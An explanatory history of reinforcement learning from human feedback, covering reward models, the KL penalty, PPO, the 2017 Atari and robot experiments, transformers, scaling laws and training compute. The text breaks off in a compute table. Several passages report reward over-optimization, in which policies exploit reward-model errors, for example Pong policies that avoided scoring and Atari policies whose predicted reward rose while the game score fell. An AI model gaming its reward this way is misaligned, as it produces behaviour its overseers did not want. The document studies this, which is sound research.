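# Pre-trained language models, rising compute and the arrival of large-scale RLHF, 2017 to 2026

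## Pre-training, compute and learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a machine-learning model on people's judgements of which of its outputs is better. Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error, using a numerical reward. When nobody can write that reward as a formula, RLHF supplies it by fitting a second model to human comparisons. In 2017 researchers used RLHF to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, then used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT. RLHF became a standard stage in building chatbots.

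The core of the method, a reward fitted to pairwise comparisons, hardly changed in those five years, but the model being trained did. A game-playing model in 2017 started from random parameters, whereas GPT-3 had already been trained on some 200 billion words of text before any labeller compared two of its answers. This suggests two explanations for the timing of large-scale RLHF: pre-trained models supplied a base that preference training needs, and rising compute determined when such models, and RLHF on them, became feasible. The two are hard to separate because most of the compute went into pre-training.

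### Language models and pre-training

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its dataset of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a passage, a program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

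Pre-training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn the input text into those probabilities. At each position in the training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the label, so the training set can run to hundreds of billions of tokens.

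Pre-training produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, to which a base model may respond with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is a good prediction because lists of quiz questions are common on the web, but it is useless as an answer. The book's web edition, the RLHF Book, gives a real example. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, correctly supplied George W. Bush, then ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by further training on Llama 3.1, also named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

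Users can get round some of this by careful prompting. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples of a task before the question. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples, with no change to its parameters. But ordinary users do not write ten examples before asking for something. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. Brown and colleagues had already noted one limitation of their objective, which was that it weighted every token equally, whether or not it mattered. The remedies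 they listed for future work included learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

### How to count compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a language model, a good estimate needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D. Kaplan and colleagues derived it as follows. Running the model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter affected the loss and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, another 4N. Hence:

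running a model ≈ 2 × N × tokens

training a model ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues wrote that this part usually accounts for less than 10% of total compute for the models they compared. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N should count only those.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers often express such large amounts in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters and reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3,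 which is about ten years of work for such a machine.

Running GPT-3 takes 2 × 175 billion, or 3.5 × 10^11, FLOP for each token. A 500-word answer, about 700 tokens, takes roughly 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP. The compute used to train GPT-3 would be enough to generate 900 billion tokens.

### RLHF in three steps

The usual recipe, which Ouyang and colleagues followed for InstructGPT, begins with demonstrations, which are good answers that labellers write to a set of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues training the base model on these answers with the same next-token loss as before. This teaches the model to respond to a prompt instead of extending it. But imitation has limits. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply. A model can copy examples of jokes, but nobody can define funniness as an objective to optimize.

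People can still say which of two jokes is funnier, and the next step uses such comparisons. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and labellers rank them by preference. They don't score each answer out of ten because, according to Hugging Face's 2022 tutorial *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, scores are noisy and different people use the scale differently. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one task yields a lot of data, though the pairs overlap heavily. Treating them as separate examples made the reward model overfit, so the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

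The reward model is a language model whose output layer gives a single number in place of token probabilities. Write r(x, A) for the reward it gives to answer A on prompt x. The link between rewards and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and makes the chance of winning equal to the item's share of the two strengths combined. With strengths written as e^r, this becomes

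P(a labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Training minimizes the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

averaged over the comparisons. If the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13; if it has the pair the wrong way round by 2, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the corrections.

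In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses the next action, here the next token. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Using the reward model instead of having labellers rate each answer makes this step affordable but also risky, because the reward model only approximates their judgement. Hugging Face warns that a policy trained to raise its score without constraints can start producing gibberish that the reward model rates highly.

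The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the model it started from. With π for the policy and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model, training maximizes the average over prompts x and sampled answers y of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The penalty on an answer is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of producing it and the starting model's. Averaged over the policy's answers, that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, in nats. Suppose the reward model scores an answer at 2.0, and the policy is now 148 times as likely to produce it as the starting model was. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the reward after the penalty is 1.5.

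Most early RLHF on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to update the policy. Schulman and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works in rounds. The policy generates a batch of answers, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in an answer, and the difference between the result and this estimate is the advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens with a negative one less likely. Because a single batch is a small, noisy sample, a large step based on it can ruin the policy. PPO therefore stops rewarding a change once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1. If the band is 20% either way and a token's old probability was 10%, PPO gives no further reward in that round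 for raising it above 12%. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this clipping as an approximation to older methods that needed more computation to enforce a similar limit.

PPO's clipping range is reset around the current policy in each round, so over many rounds the policy could still move far from the original model. The KL penalty is based on the distance from that original model throughout the run.

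### Four conditions for large-scale RLHF

Reinforcement learning works only if the starting policy sometimes produces good outputs, because it can only strengthen what the policy has tried. If every sample is equally bad, the scores provide no basis for improvement. For small problems, a random start is good enough. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that can only turn a heater on or off, where random switching soon finds something that works. But with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token answers, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that pre-training on large amounts of text is necessary to give the policy a workable initial representation of language. If a base model answers well one time in a hundred, a batch of 500 samples will contain about five good answers to reinforce.

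Researchers disagree about how much of a model's final ability comes from pre-training. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge and capability from pre-training, and that later training mostly selects a style. Lambert agrees that the base model sets most of the potential, but he rejects the idea that later training is superficial. He thinks only light training recipes are limited to drawing out what the base model already has.

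The reward model also has to detect when a summary leaves out the main point, or when an answer is fluent but wrong. A network trained from scratch on some tens of thousands of comparisons would have to learn English from them as well. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from an SFT model, so both it and the policy benefited from pre-training. Hugging Face suggests, as an intuition, that a reward model needs about as much capacity to understand a text as a model needs to write it. InstructGPT is evidence against a strict version of this, since a reward model of 6 billion parameters was used to train a policy of 175 billion. The smaller reward model saved a lot of compute, and training reward models with 175 billion parameters had sometimes been unstable.

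Sampling and updating at scale takes compute. The counting rules above give a rough price for each token that a policy of GPT-3's size writes during training, with a reward model and a value function of 6 billion parameters each:

| Work for each generated token | Rule | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the token | 2 × 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| Frozen starting model scores it for the KL penalty | 2 × 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^11 |
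| Reward model reads it | 2 × 6 billion | 0.1 × 10^11 |
| Update to the policy | 6 × 175 billion | 10.5 × 10^11 |
| Update to the value function | 6 × 6 billion | 0.4 × 10^11 |
| Total | | about 18 × 10^11 |

That is about 1.7 times the compute used per token in pre-training, and more if the program makes several updates from each batch. Yet a run that generated 100 million tokens would use only about 2 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pre-training. By this estimate, a laboratory that can afford to train GPT-3 can also afford a modest RLHF run on it. Others need to obtain a base model and then enough hardware to hold several networks at once. Hugging Face noted in 2022 that updating every parameter of a model with 10 billion or more was prohibitively expensive, and that some teams froze part of the network for that reason.

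Finally, human labels are expensive. Hugging Face estimated that a project usually needs around 50,000 labelled comparisons, which cost less than hiring people to write good answers but more than most academic groups could afford. According to Lambert, the need for data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million shut out open projects after ChatGPT. If such a budget bought 50,000 comparisons and nothing else, each would cost between $2 and $20. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which answer people prefer. Better preparation can reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added a stage of preference training between pre-training and training on human comparisons because it found that the model then learned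 more from each label.

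## 2017: human preferences train game players and simulated robots

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train a neural network to play Atari games or move a simulated robot just by comparing short video clips of its behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it isn't clear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensors. A rough formula for the reward often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrations can sometimes replace the formula, but a person can't easily demonstrate how to control a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body.

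Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but their experiments had mostly used much simpler problems, some with only four degrees of freedom, or hand-coded features. Deep reinforcement learning needs far more experience. An Atari run in the 2017 study lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Paying someone the US minimum wage to watch all of it once would have cost about $6,700. With a reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of the play.

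### Three processes at once

The training program ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy played the game or moved the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward model's predicted reward. The second took pairs of one- to two-second clips from this activity and sent them to a person, who took three to five seconds on average to pick the better clip, call a tie or mark the pair as impossible to compare. The third kept refitting the reward model to these comparisons and passed each new version back to the first process.

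The formula was the Bradley-Terry model described above, with a clip's reward equal to the sum of the rewards for its steps. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better, and without this assumption such a mistake would produce a very large loss.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons, and the program averaged their outputs. To choose which pairs people would compare, the program drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most, since a comparison that all three already predict adds little. The team called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

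Because the policies started from random parameters, a quarter of the comparisons in the robot tasks, and the first 500 in each Atari game, showed clips of an untrained policy. A random start could work because even aimless movement gave people something to judge. Labellers for Hopper, a one-legged robot, had instructions to prefer movement to the right and to rank standing still above moving left, and a robot moving at random does some of each. The reward models were tiny. Those for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and the Atari design implies about 65,000 to 215,000 parameters per network, depending on how its layers treat the edges of the image.

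### What the comparisons achieved

On eight simulated-robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as policies trained on the task's true reward. To see how much human error mattered, the team also used a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results are less solid than the simulated ones because each came from a single run, and on two tasks one of the researchers gave the feedback.

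The Atari results were mixed. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and the team blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model could not use it. With simulated labels, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or approach ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but on Space Invaders and Breakout the policy improved and never matched it. Human labels were often about as useful as 40% fewer simulated ones. On Qbert, the policy trained with human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, training with human labels worked better than reinforcement learning on the game's own score. A random player rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

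The backflip was a better test of the method for its intended use, because nobody had a reward function for it. The researchers trained Hopper to flip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. They used another 800 to train a two-legged robot to run on one leg.

When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model fitted only the kind of play that an untrained policy produces. On Pong, some of the resulting policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the policy learns. The Pong failure is an early case of reward over-optimization, in which a policy earns a high predicted reward for behaviour that nobody wanted.

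### $25 of compute and $36 of labour

According to a footnote in the paper, training on an Atari game took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card. The machine rented for $700 a month, so a run cost about $25. A person took roughly five hours to make some 5,000 comparisons, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

From these figures the team concluded that asking for fewer labels would bring diminishing returns. The reward model had already cut human feedback by a factor of about 1,000, and labour now cost about as much as computing. Halving the comparisons would save $18 of the $61 total, and cutting them by 90% would save just over half of it, because the cost of computing would stay the same.

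This balance depended on very small networks and minimum-wage labour. A K80 can perform at most about 9 trillion operations a second, so a day's training on one used less than 0.01 petaflop/s-days. Pre-training GPT-3 took several hundred thousand times as much. A university group could have paid for hundreds of such runs in 2017, so compute did not stop anyone from applying RLHF to games.

### Demonstrations as a better starting point

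The random start soon proved limiting. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a policy exploring at random reaches few different situations, so its clips look much alike and comparing them provides little information. They estimated that a person making comparisons supplies at most a few hundred bits of information an hour. In games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a large share of the simulated labels were ties because neither clip contained any reward.

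To fix this, they recorded an expert game tester playing three to nine rounds of each of nine games. The policy learned to imitate these recordings before comparisons and reinforcement learning began. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, up to 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. With demonstrations, and with extra comparisons that automatically ranked the expert's clips above the policy's, scores reached about 3,000 on Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 on Private Eye, while the expert averaged about 33,000 and 72,000. On Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without. Most of these experiments used simulated labels, but they isolate the effect of the starting policy well because the comparisons came from the same source with and without demonstrations.

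Demonstrations did not always help. On Enduro they lowered the score, because the expert was not very good at the game.

Ibarz and colleagues also confirmed that it is risky to stop updating a reward model while a policy trains on it. They froze the finished reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies learned to exploit errors in the reward models, so the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. When people kept labelling during training, they could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared.

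An appendix reports an early attempt at a pre-trained reward model. Normally both the policy and the reward model had to learn from scratch to interpret the screen. The team tried reusing parts of an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR, a set of small photographs. This reduced the number of comparisons needed on a few games, but only slightly, so the Atari results gave little support for pre-training the reward model. Perhaps photographs have too little in common with Atari graphics, or perhaps the games were so simple that pre-training could not help much.

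### Reinforcement learning on text before large pre-trained models

Other researchers had been applying deep reinforcement learning to text since at least 2015. Most of them used recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time, and trained each network for a single task.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to write headlines, caption photos and translate German into English. Their translation network, with 256 hidden units, first learned to predict each next word in 153,000 sentences translated by people. They then introduced reinforcement learning gradually, starting with the last two or three words of each sentence and eventually covering all of them. The reward was BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the output shares with a human reference, except for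 headlines, which used a similar measure called ROUGE-2. Scores rose by one to three points across the tasks. The team needed the supervised stage because they never got reinforcement learning to converge from a random policy. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, still described these methods as noisy and poorly suited to large vocabularies, and cited work by Choshen and colleagues showing that they took very long to converge in translation.

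A second network can make the learning signal less noisy. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained such a network, called a critic, to estimate the BLEU score that the finished translation would get for each possible next word. They saw that the translator and critic could not both start out random, because random translations get almost no reward for the critic to learn from, and a random critic gives the translator useless estimates. So they trained the translator on human translations first, then the critic on the translator's output, and finally both together. On 12 million English-French pairs, the method gained 1.5 BLEU points with the simplest way of generating text and 0.4 when the program searched over several candidates. But the critic needed the correct translation as an input, so the method could train only on sentences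 that someone had already translated.

BLEU and ROUGE were also poor stand-ins for quality. When Ranzato and colleagues trained their headline-writing network on ROUGE-2, it scored 5.8 on BLEU, below the 8.2 of the network with only supervised training. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Google researchers raised BLEU scores with reinforcement learning in 2016 but found no matching improvement in human ratings of the translations.

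A month after the Atari paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) used simulated ratings to test whether a translation system could learn from human ratings. The simulated ratings were BLEU scores with added noise, modelled on how much real people's ratings of 7,200 translated sentences had varied. Noise at the human level cut the gains from training by about 30%. The method had no reward model, so every translation needed its own rating, and one pass through the German data required about 167,000 ratings.

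Their results also depended heavily on the starting point. They trained one German-English network fully on human translations and another for only a single pass through them. Reinforcement learning with noise-free scores raised the weak network from 19.2 to 26.2 on their sentence-level measure, and the strong one from 38.3 to 41.1. The weak network gained more but still finished far below the strong one's starting score.

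Ratings from real users were harder to use. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler discussed an earlier project in which 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles, from users of an e-commerce site, had failed to improve a translation system. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cited the same case as evidence that noise in real feedback can prevent learning altogether.

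In their own experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues asked university students to judge 800 translations more carefully. The goal was to adapt a translator already trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs to transcripts of TED talks. The team fitted a reward model to the ratings and used it for reinforcement learning, which raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1. In a simulation with unlimited accurate rewards, BLEU reached 32.5. Much of the gap probably came from the reward model, whose scores correlated at only 0.22 in absolute value with a standard measure of translation error. Pairwise comparisons raised BLEU by 0.8 points, less than the 1.1 from five-point ratings, whereas Christiano and colleagues had found that comparisons worked much better than scores on their simulated robots. With so few translations, the difference may reflect overfitting more than any general advantage of ratings.

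### The origin of the KL penalty

The KL penalty came from work on music and chemistry. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) objected that earlier systems used supervised training only as a starting point, then let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned. This is dangerous when the reward is incomplete, as with rules of music theory, which don't define a beautiful melody.

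The team therefore kept a frozen copy of the pre-trained network and penalized divergence from it, using an objective equivalent to the RLHF one given earlier. The idea came from a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a prior policy. In tests, the team used this method with rules of music theory to train a network whose melodies people found more pleasing than the original network's. They also used it with measures of drug-likeness to guide the design of molecules.

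Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) then applied the method to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They started from recurrent networks pre-trained on dialogue, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and over several months collected people's chats with more than 40 different models. They argued that asking users to press a button for good replies does not scale, so they took rewards from signs such as positive sentiment and longer conversations. These signals were easy to collect but indirect, since a long conversation is not necessarily a good one. The policy had to learn from a fixed set of past chats, and the KL penalty kept it close to replies that were likely under the pre-trained model.

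*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's first application of the method to GPT-2, adopted the penalty from this work. It also describes a concurrent project in which Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from human evaluations of news summaries and optimized it with reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues distinguished their own project by its range of tasks and larger computational scale.

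### Which conditions held in 2017

Most of the games and robot tasks met all four conditions for RLHF. A random policy did enough for people to compare its attempts, a small network could learn the reward from a few thousand labels, and the computing and the labour each cost tens of dollars. In games where points were rare, a random policy did too little for people to compare, but demonstrations largely made up for this.

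For text, a workable starting policy existed only where people had already written many thousands of correct outputs, as in translation, and those tasks had the least need for a learned reward. Compute was sufficient for the networks being trained. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a batch of reinforcement learning took 41 seconds, against 18 for supervised training. Labels were a bigger problem, because the plentiful ones were unreliable and the careful ones numbered in the hundreds. A reward model that could judge language was the condition furthest from being met. A network can learn what a good rally in Pong looks like from a few thousand comparisons, but 800 rated translations were far too few to teach one to tell good English from bad.

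## How pre-trained language models and their compute grew, 2017 to 2026

The text needed to teach a network English already existed in vast quantities and needed no human ratings. In early 2017, researchers lacked both a network that could learn from billions of words in a reasonable time and evidence that such learning would carry over to other tasks. They had both by the end of 2018. After that, the models changed mostly in size, and the largest known training run of 2026 used roughly ten million times as much compute as the first GPT.

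### The transformer

A recurrent network updates an internal state after each word it reads. Each update depends on the previous state, so the calculations have to run in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units that can work in parallel, but most of them sit idle when calculations run this way.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the sequence. Their network, the transformer, relates the words of a passage to one another directly, through an operation called attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, named the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. The layer turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, then outputs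 the average of the values under those weights. In "the suitcase didn't fit in the car because it was too big", the layer can give "suitcase" a high weight when it processes "it". For a whole passage the formula is

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights.

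Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the passage becomes a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very efficiently. A language model also hides later tokens from earlier ones, so that each prediction uses only the tokens before the one being predicted. One pass over 1,024 tokens then yields 1,024 next-token predictions to learn from. But the number of token pairs grows with the square of the passage's length.

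Transformers immediately improved machine translation. Google's 2016 recurrent system, in which reinforcement learning had raised BLEU without improving human ratings, scored 24.6 BLEU on English to German after 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP of training. The smaller of the two main transformers scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute. The larger one scored 28.4 after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

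This parallelism helps only with text that already exists. A transformer still generates new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Pre-training therefore benefited fully from the new design, but RLHF benefited only partly because the policy has to generate its own answers.

### One model for many tasks

The first evidence for transfer came from a recurrent network. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) trained a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued training it on text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally trained it to classify that text. This method, ULMFiT, cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of the six datasets they tried. With 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. Preference training needed this kind of saving because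 careful human judgements were scarce.

OpenAI combined this idea with the transformer in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018) trained GPT-1, a model with 117 million parameters, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. To fine-tune it, they added a single output layer and rewrote each task as a string of tokens. For example, when the task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, they joined the two sentences with a marker. The same pre-trained model set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, usually after three passes through the task's data. When they skipped pre-training and trained the same network directly on the tasks, its average score fell by 14.8%.

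Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) followed in October. It hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. This worked better than GPT-1 for classifying text and finding answers in it, and BERT set records on eleven tasks. But a model trained to use the words on both sides of a gap is poorly suited to writing. For RLHF, BERT could have served as the start of a reward model but would have made an awkward policy, while GPT-1's next-token objective suited both.

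### GPT-2 and tasks without training

Fine-tuning still required a labelled dataset for each task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested how much a larger model could do without one. Their model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. To select for quality, they used existing human ratings, choosing pages linked in posts that users of the forum Reddit had rated well. On CoQA, a test of reading comprehension, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.

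Other results were much weaker. To get a summary, the team put "TL;DR:" (short for "too long; didn't read") after an article. By the usual automatic measure, the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, though this was about five times the rate of the smallest model in the study. Its ability to write pages of fluent prose was new, however, and OpenAI held back the full model for nine months out of concern about misuse. This fluency also made GPT-2 a much better starting point for RLHF than anything available in 2017, because most of its samples were fluent enough for people to compare them on content.

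### The scaling laws

GPT-2 improved steadily with size, and it was still underfitting its training text at 1.5 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues turned this observation into a forecast in January 2020. They trained a large number of transformers of different sizes, on different amounts of text, and found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, tokens and compute. Details such as the network's depth and width mattered little by comparison. With plenty of data, the law for parameters was

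L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where L is the loss in nats per token and N leaves out the parameters that only store the vocabulary. For 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives 2.30 nats, and for 175 billion it gives 1.60. A loss of 2.30 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10%, and 1.60 means about 20%. So a model with 117 times as many parameters assigns the right token twice the probability. The exponent is small, and progress by this route is correspondingly expensive: ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16%, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many.

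Loss fell even more slowly with compute, dropping by about 11% for each tenfold increase, even with the best choice of model size. But the lines stayed straight over several orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off, so a laboratory could estimate the loss from a training run before paying for it.

Four months later, Brown and colleagues tested the trend with GPT-3, training eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with small deviations. Their fit for loss, 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, gives 1.73 nats for the largest model.

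The eight sizes of GPT-3 showed more about what a model could be used for than the formula for loss did. Given a few examples, the model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit additions about half the time, and the full GPT-3 nearly always did. Brown and colleagues also asked people whether short news articles had been written by a person or a machine. The readers were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, which is close to chance. By then, a pre-trained model could write passages that people struggled to tell from human work, but it didn't reliably write what a user wanted.

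### The correction of 2022

Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out how to divide a compute budget. They advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3 was trained on just 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Kaplan and colleagues' advice was wrong. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a little over three times as many of each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for short and long runs, which made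 training on more tokens look less useful than it was.

One of the formulas they fitted separates the two kinds of shortage:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too few tokens. For GPT-3 the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little data. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens would have the same predicted loss of 2.00 nats and take a third of GPT-3's compute to train. A later replication by Besiroglu and colleagues obtained different constants, so these figures are rough, but it supported the nearly equal split.

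DeepMind tested the rule on a full-sized model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The company's earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The correction also meant that RLHF could start from a smaller base model of similar quality to GPT-3, though this was not its purpose. By the counting rules given earlier, reinforcement learning on a 15-billion-parameter policy would take about a twelfth of GPT-3's compute per token for the policy's own work, and far less memory.

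### Training compute from GPT-1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute from its 2023 report on the model, and most other leading developers have since done much the same. It did disclose that it had predicted the final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so the scaling laws had become a planning tool. Outsiders have to rely on estimates of the compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of models, infers some figures from benchmark scores when developers reveal too little to calculate them. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, the Italian version of a *New York Times* article, gives totals for several generations of GPT.

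In the table below, "est." marks an outside estimate or a calculation from the 6 × N × D rule. The other compute figures come from the developers.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | about 100 billion (est.) | 8.3 × 10^19 | 0.96 | 8 GPUs |
| BERT-Large (2018) | 340 million | about 130 billion (est.) | 2.7 × 10^20 (est.) | 3 (est.) | 64 Google TPU chips |
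| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | not disclosed | 5 × 10^21 (est.) | 58 (est.) | not disclosed |
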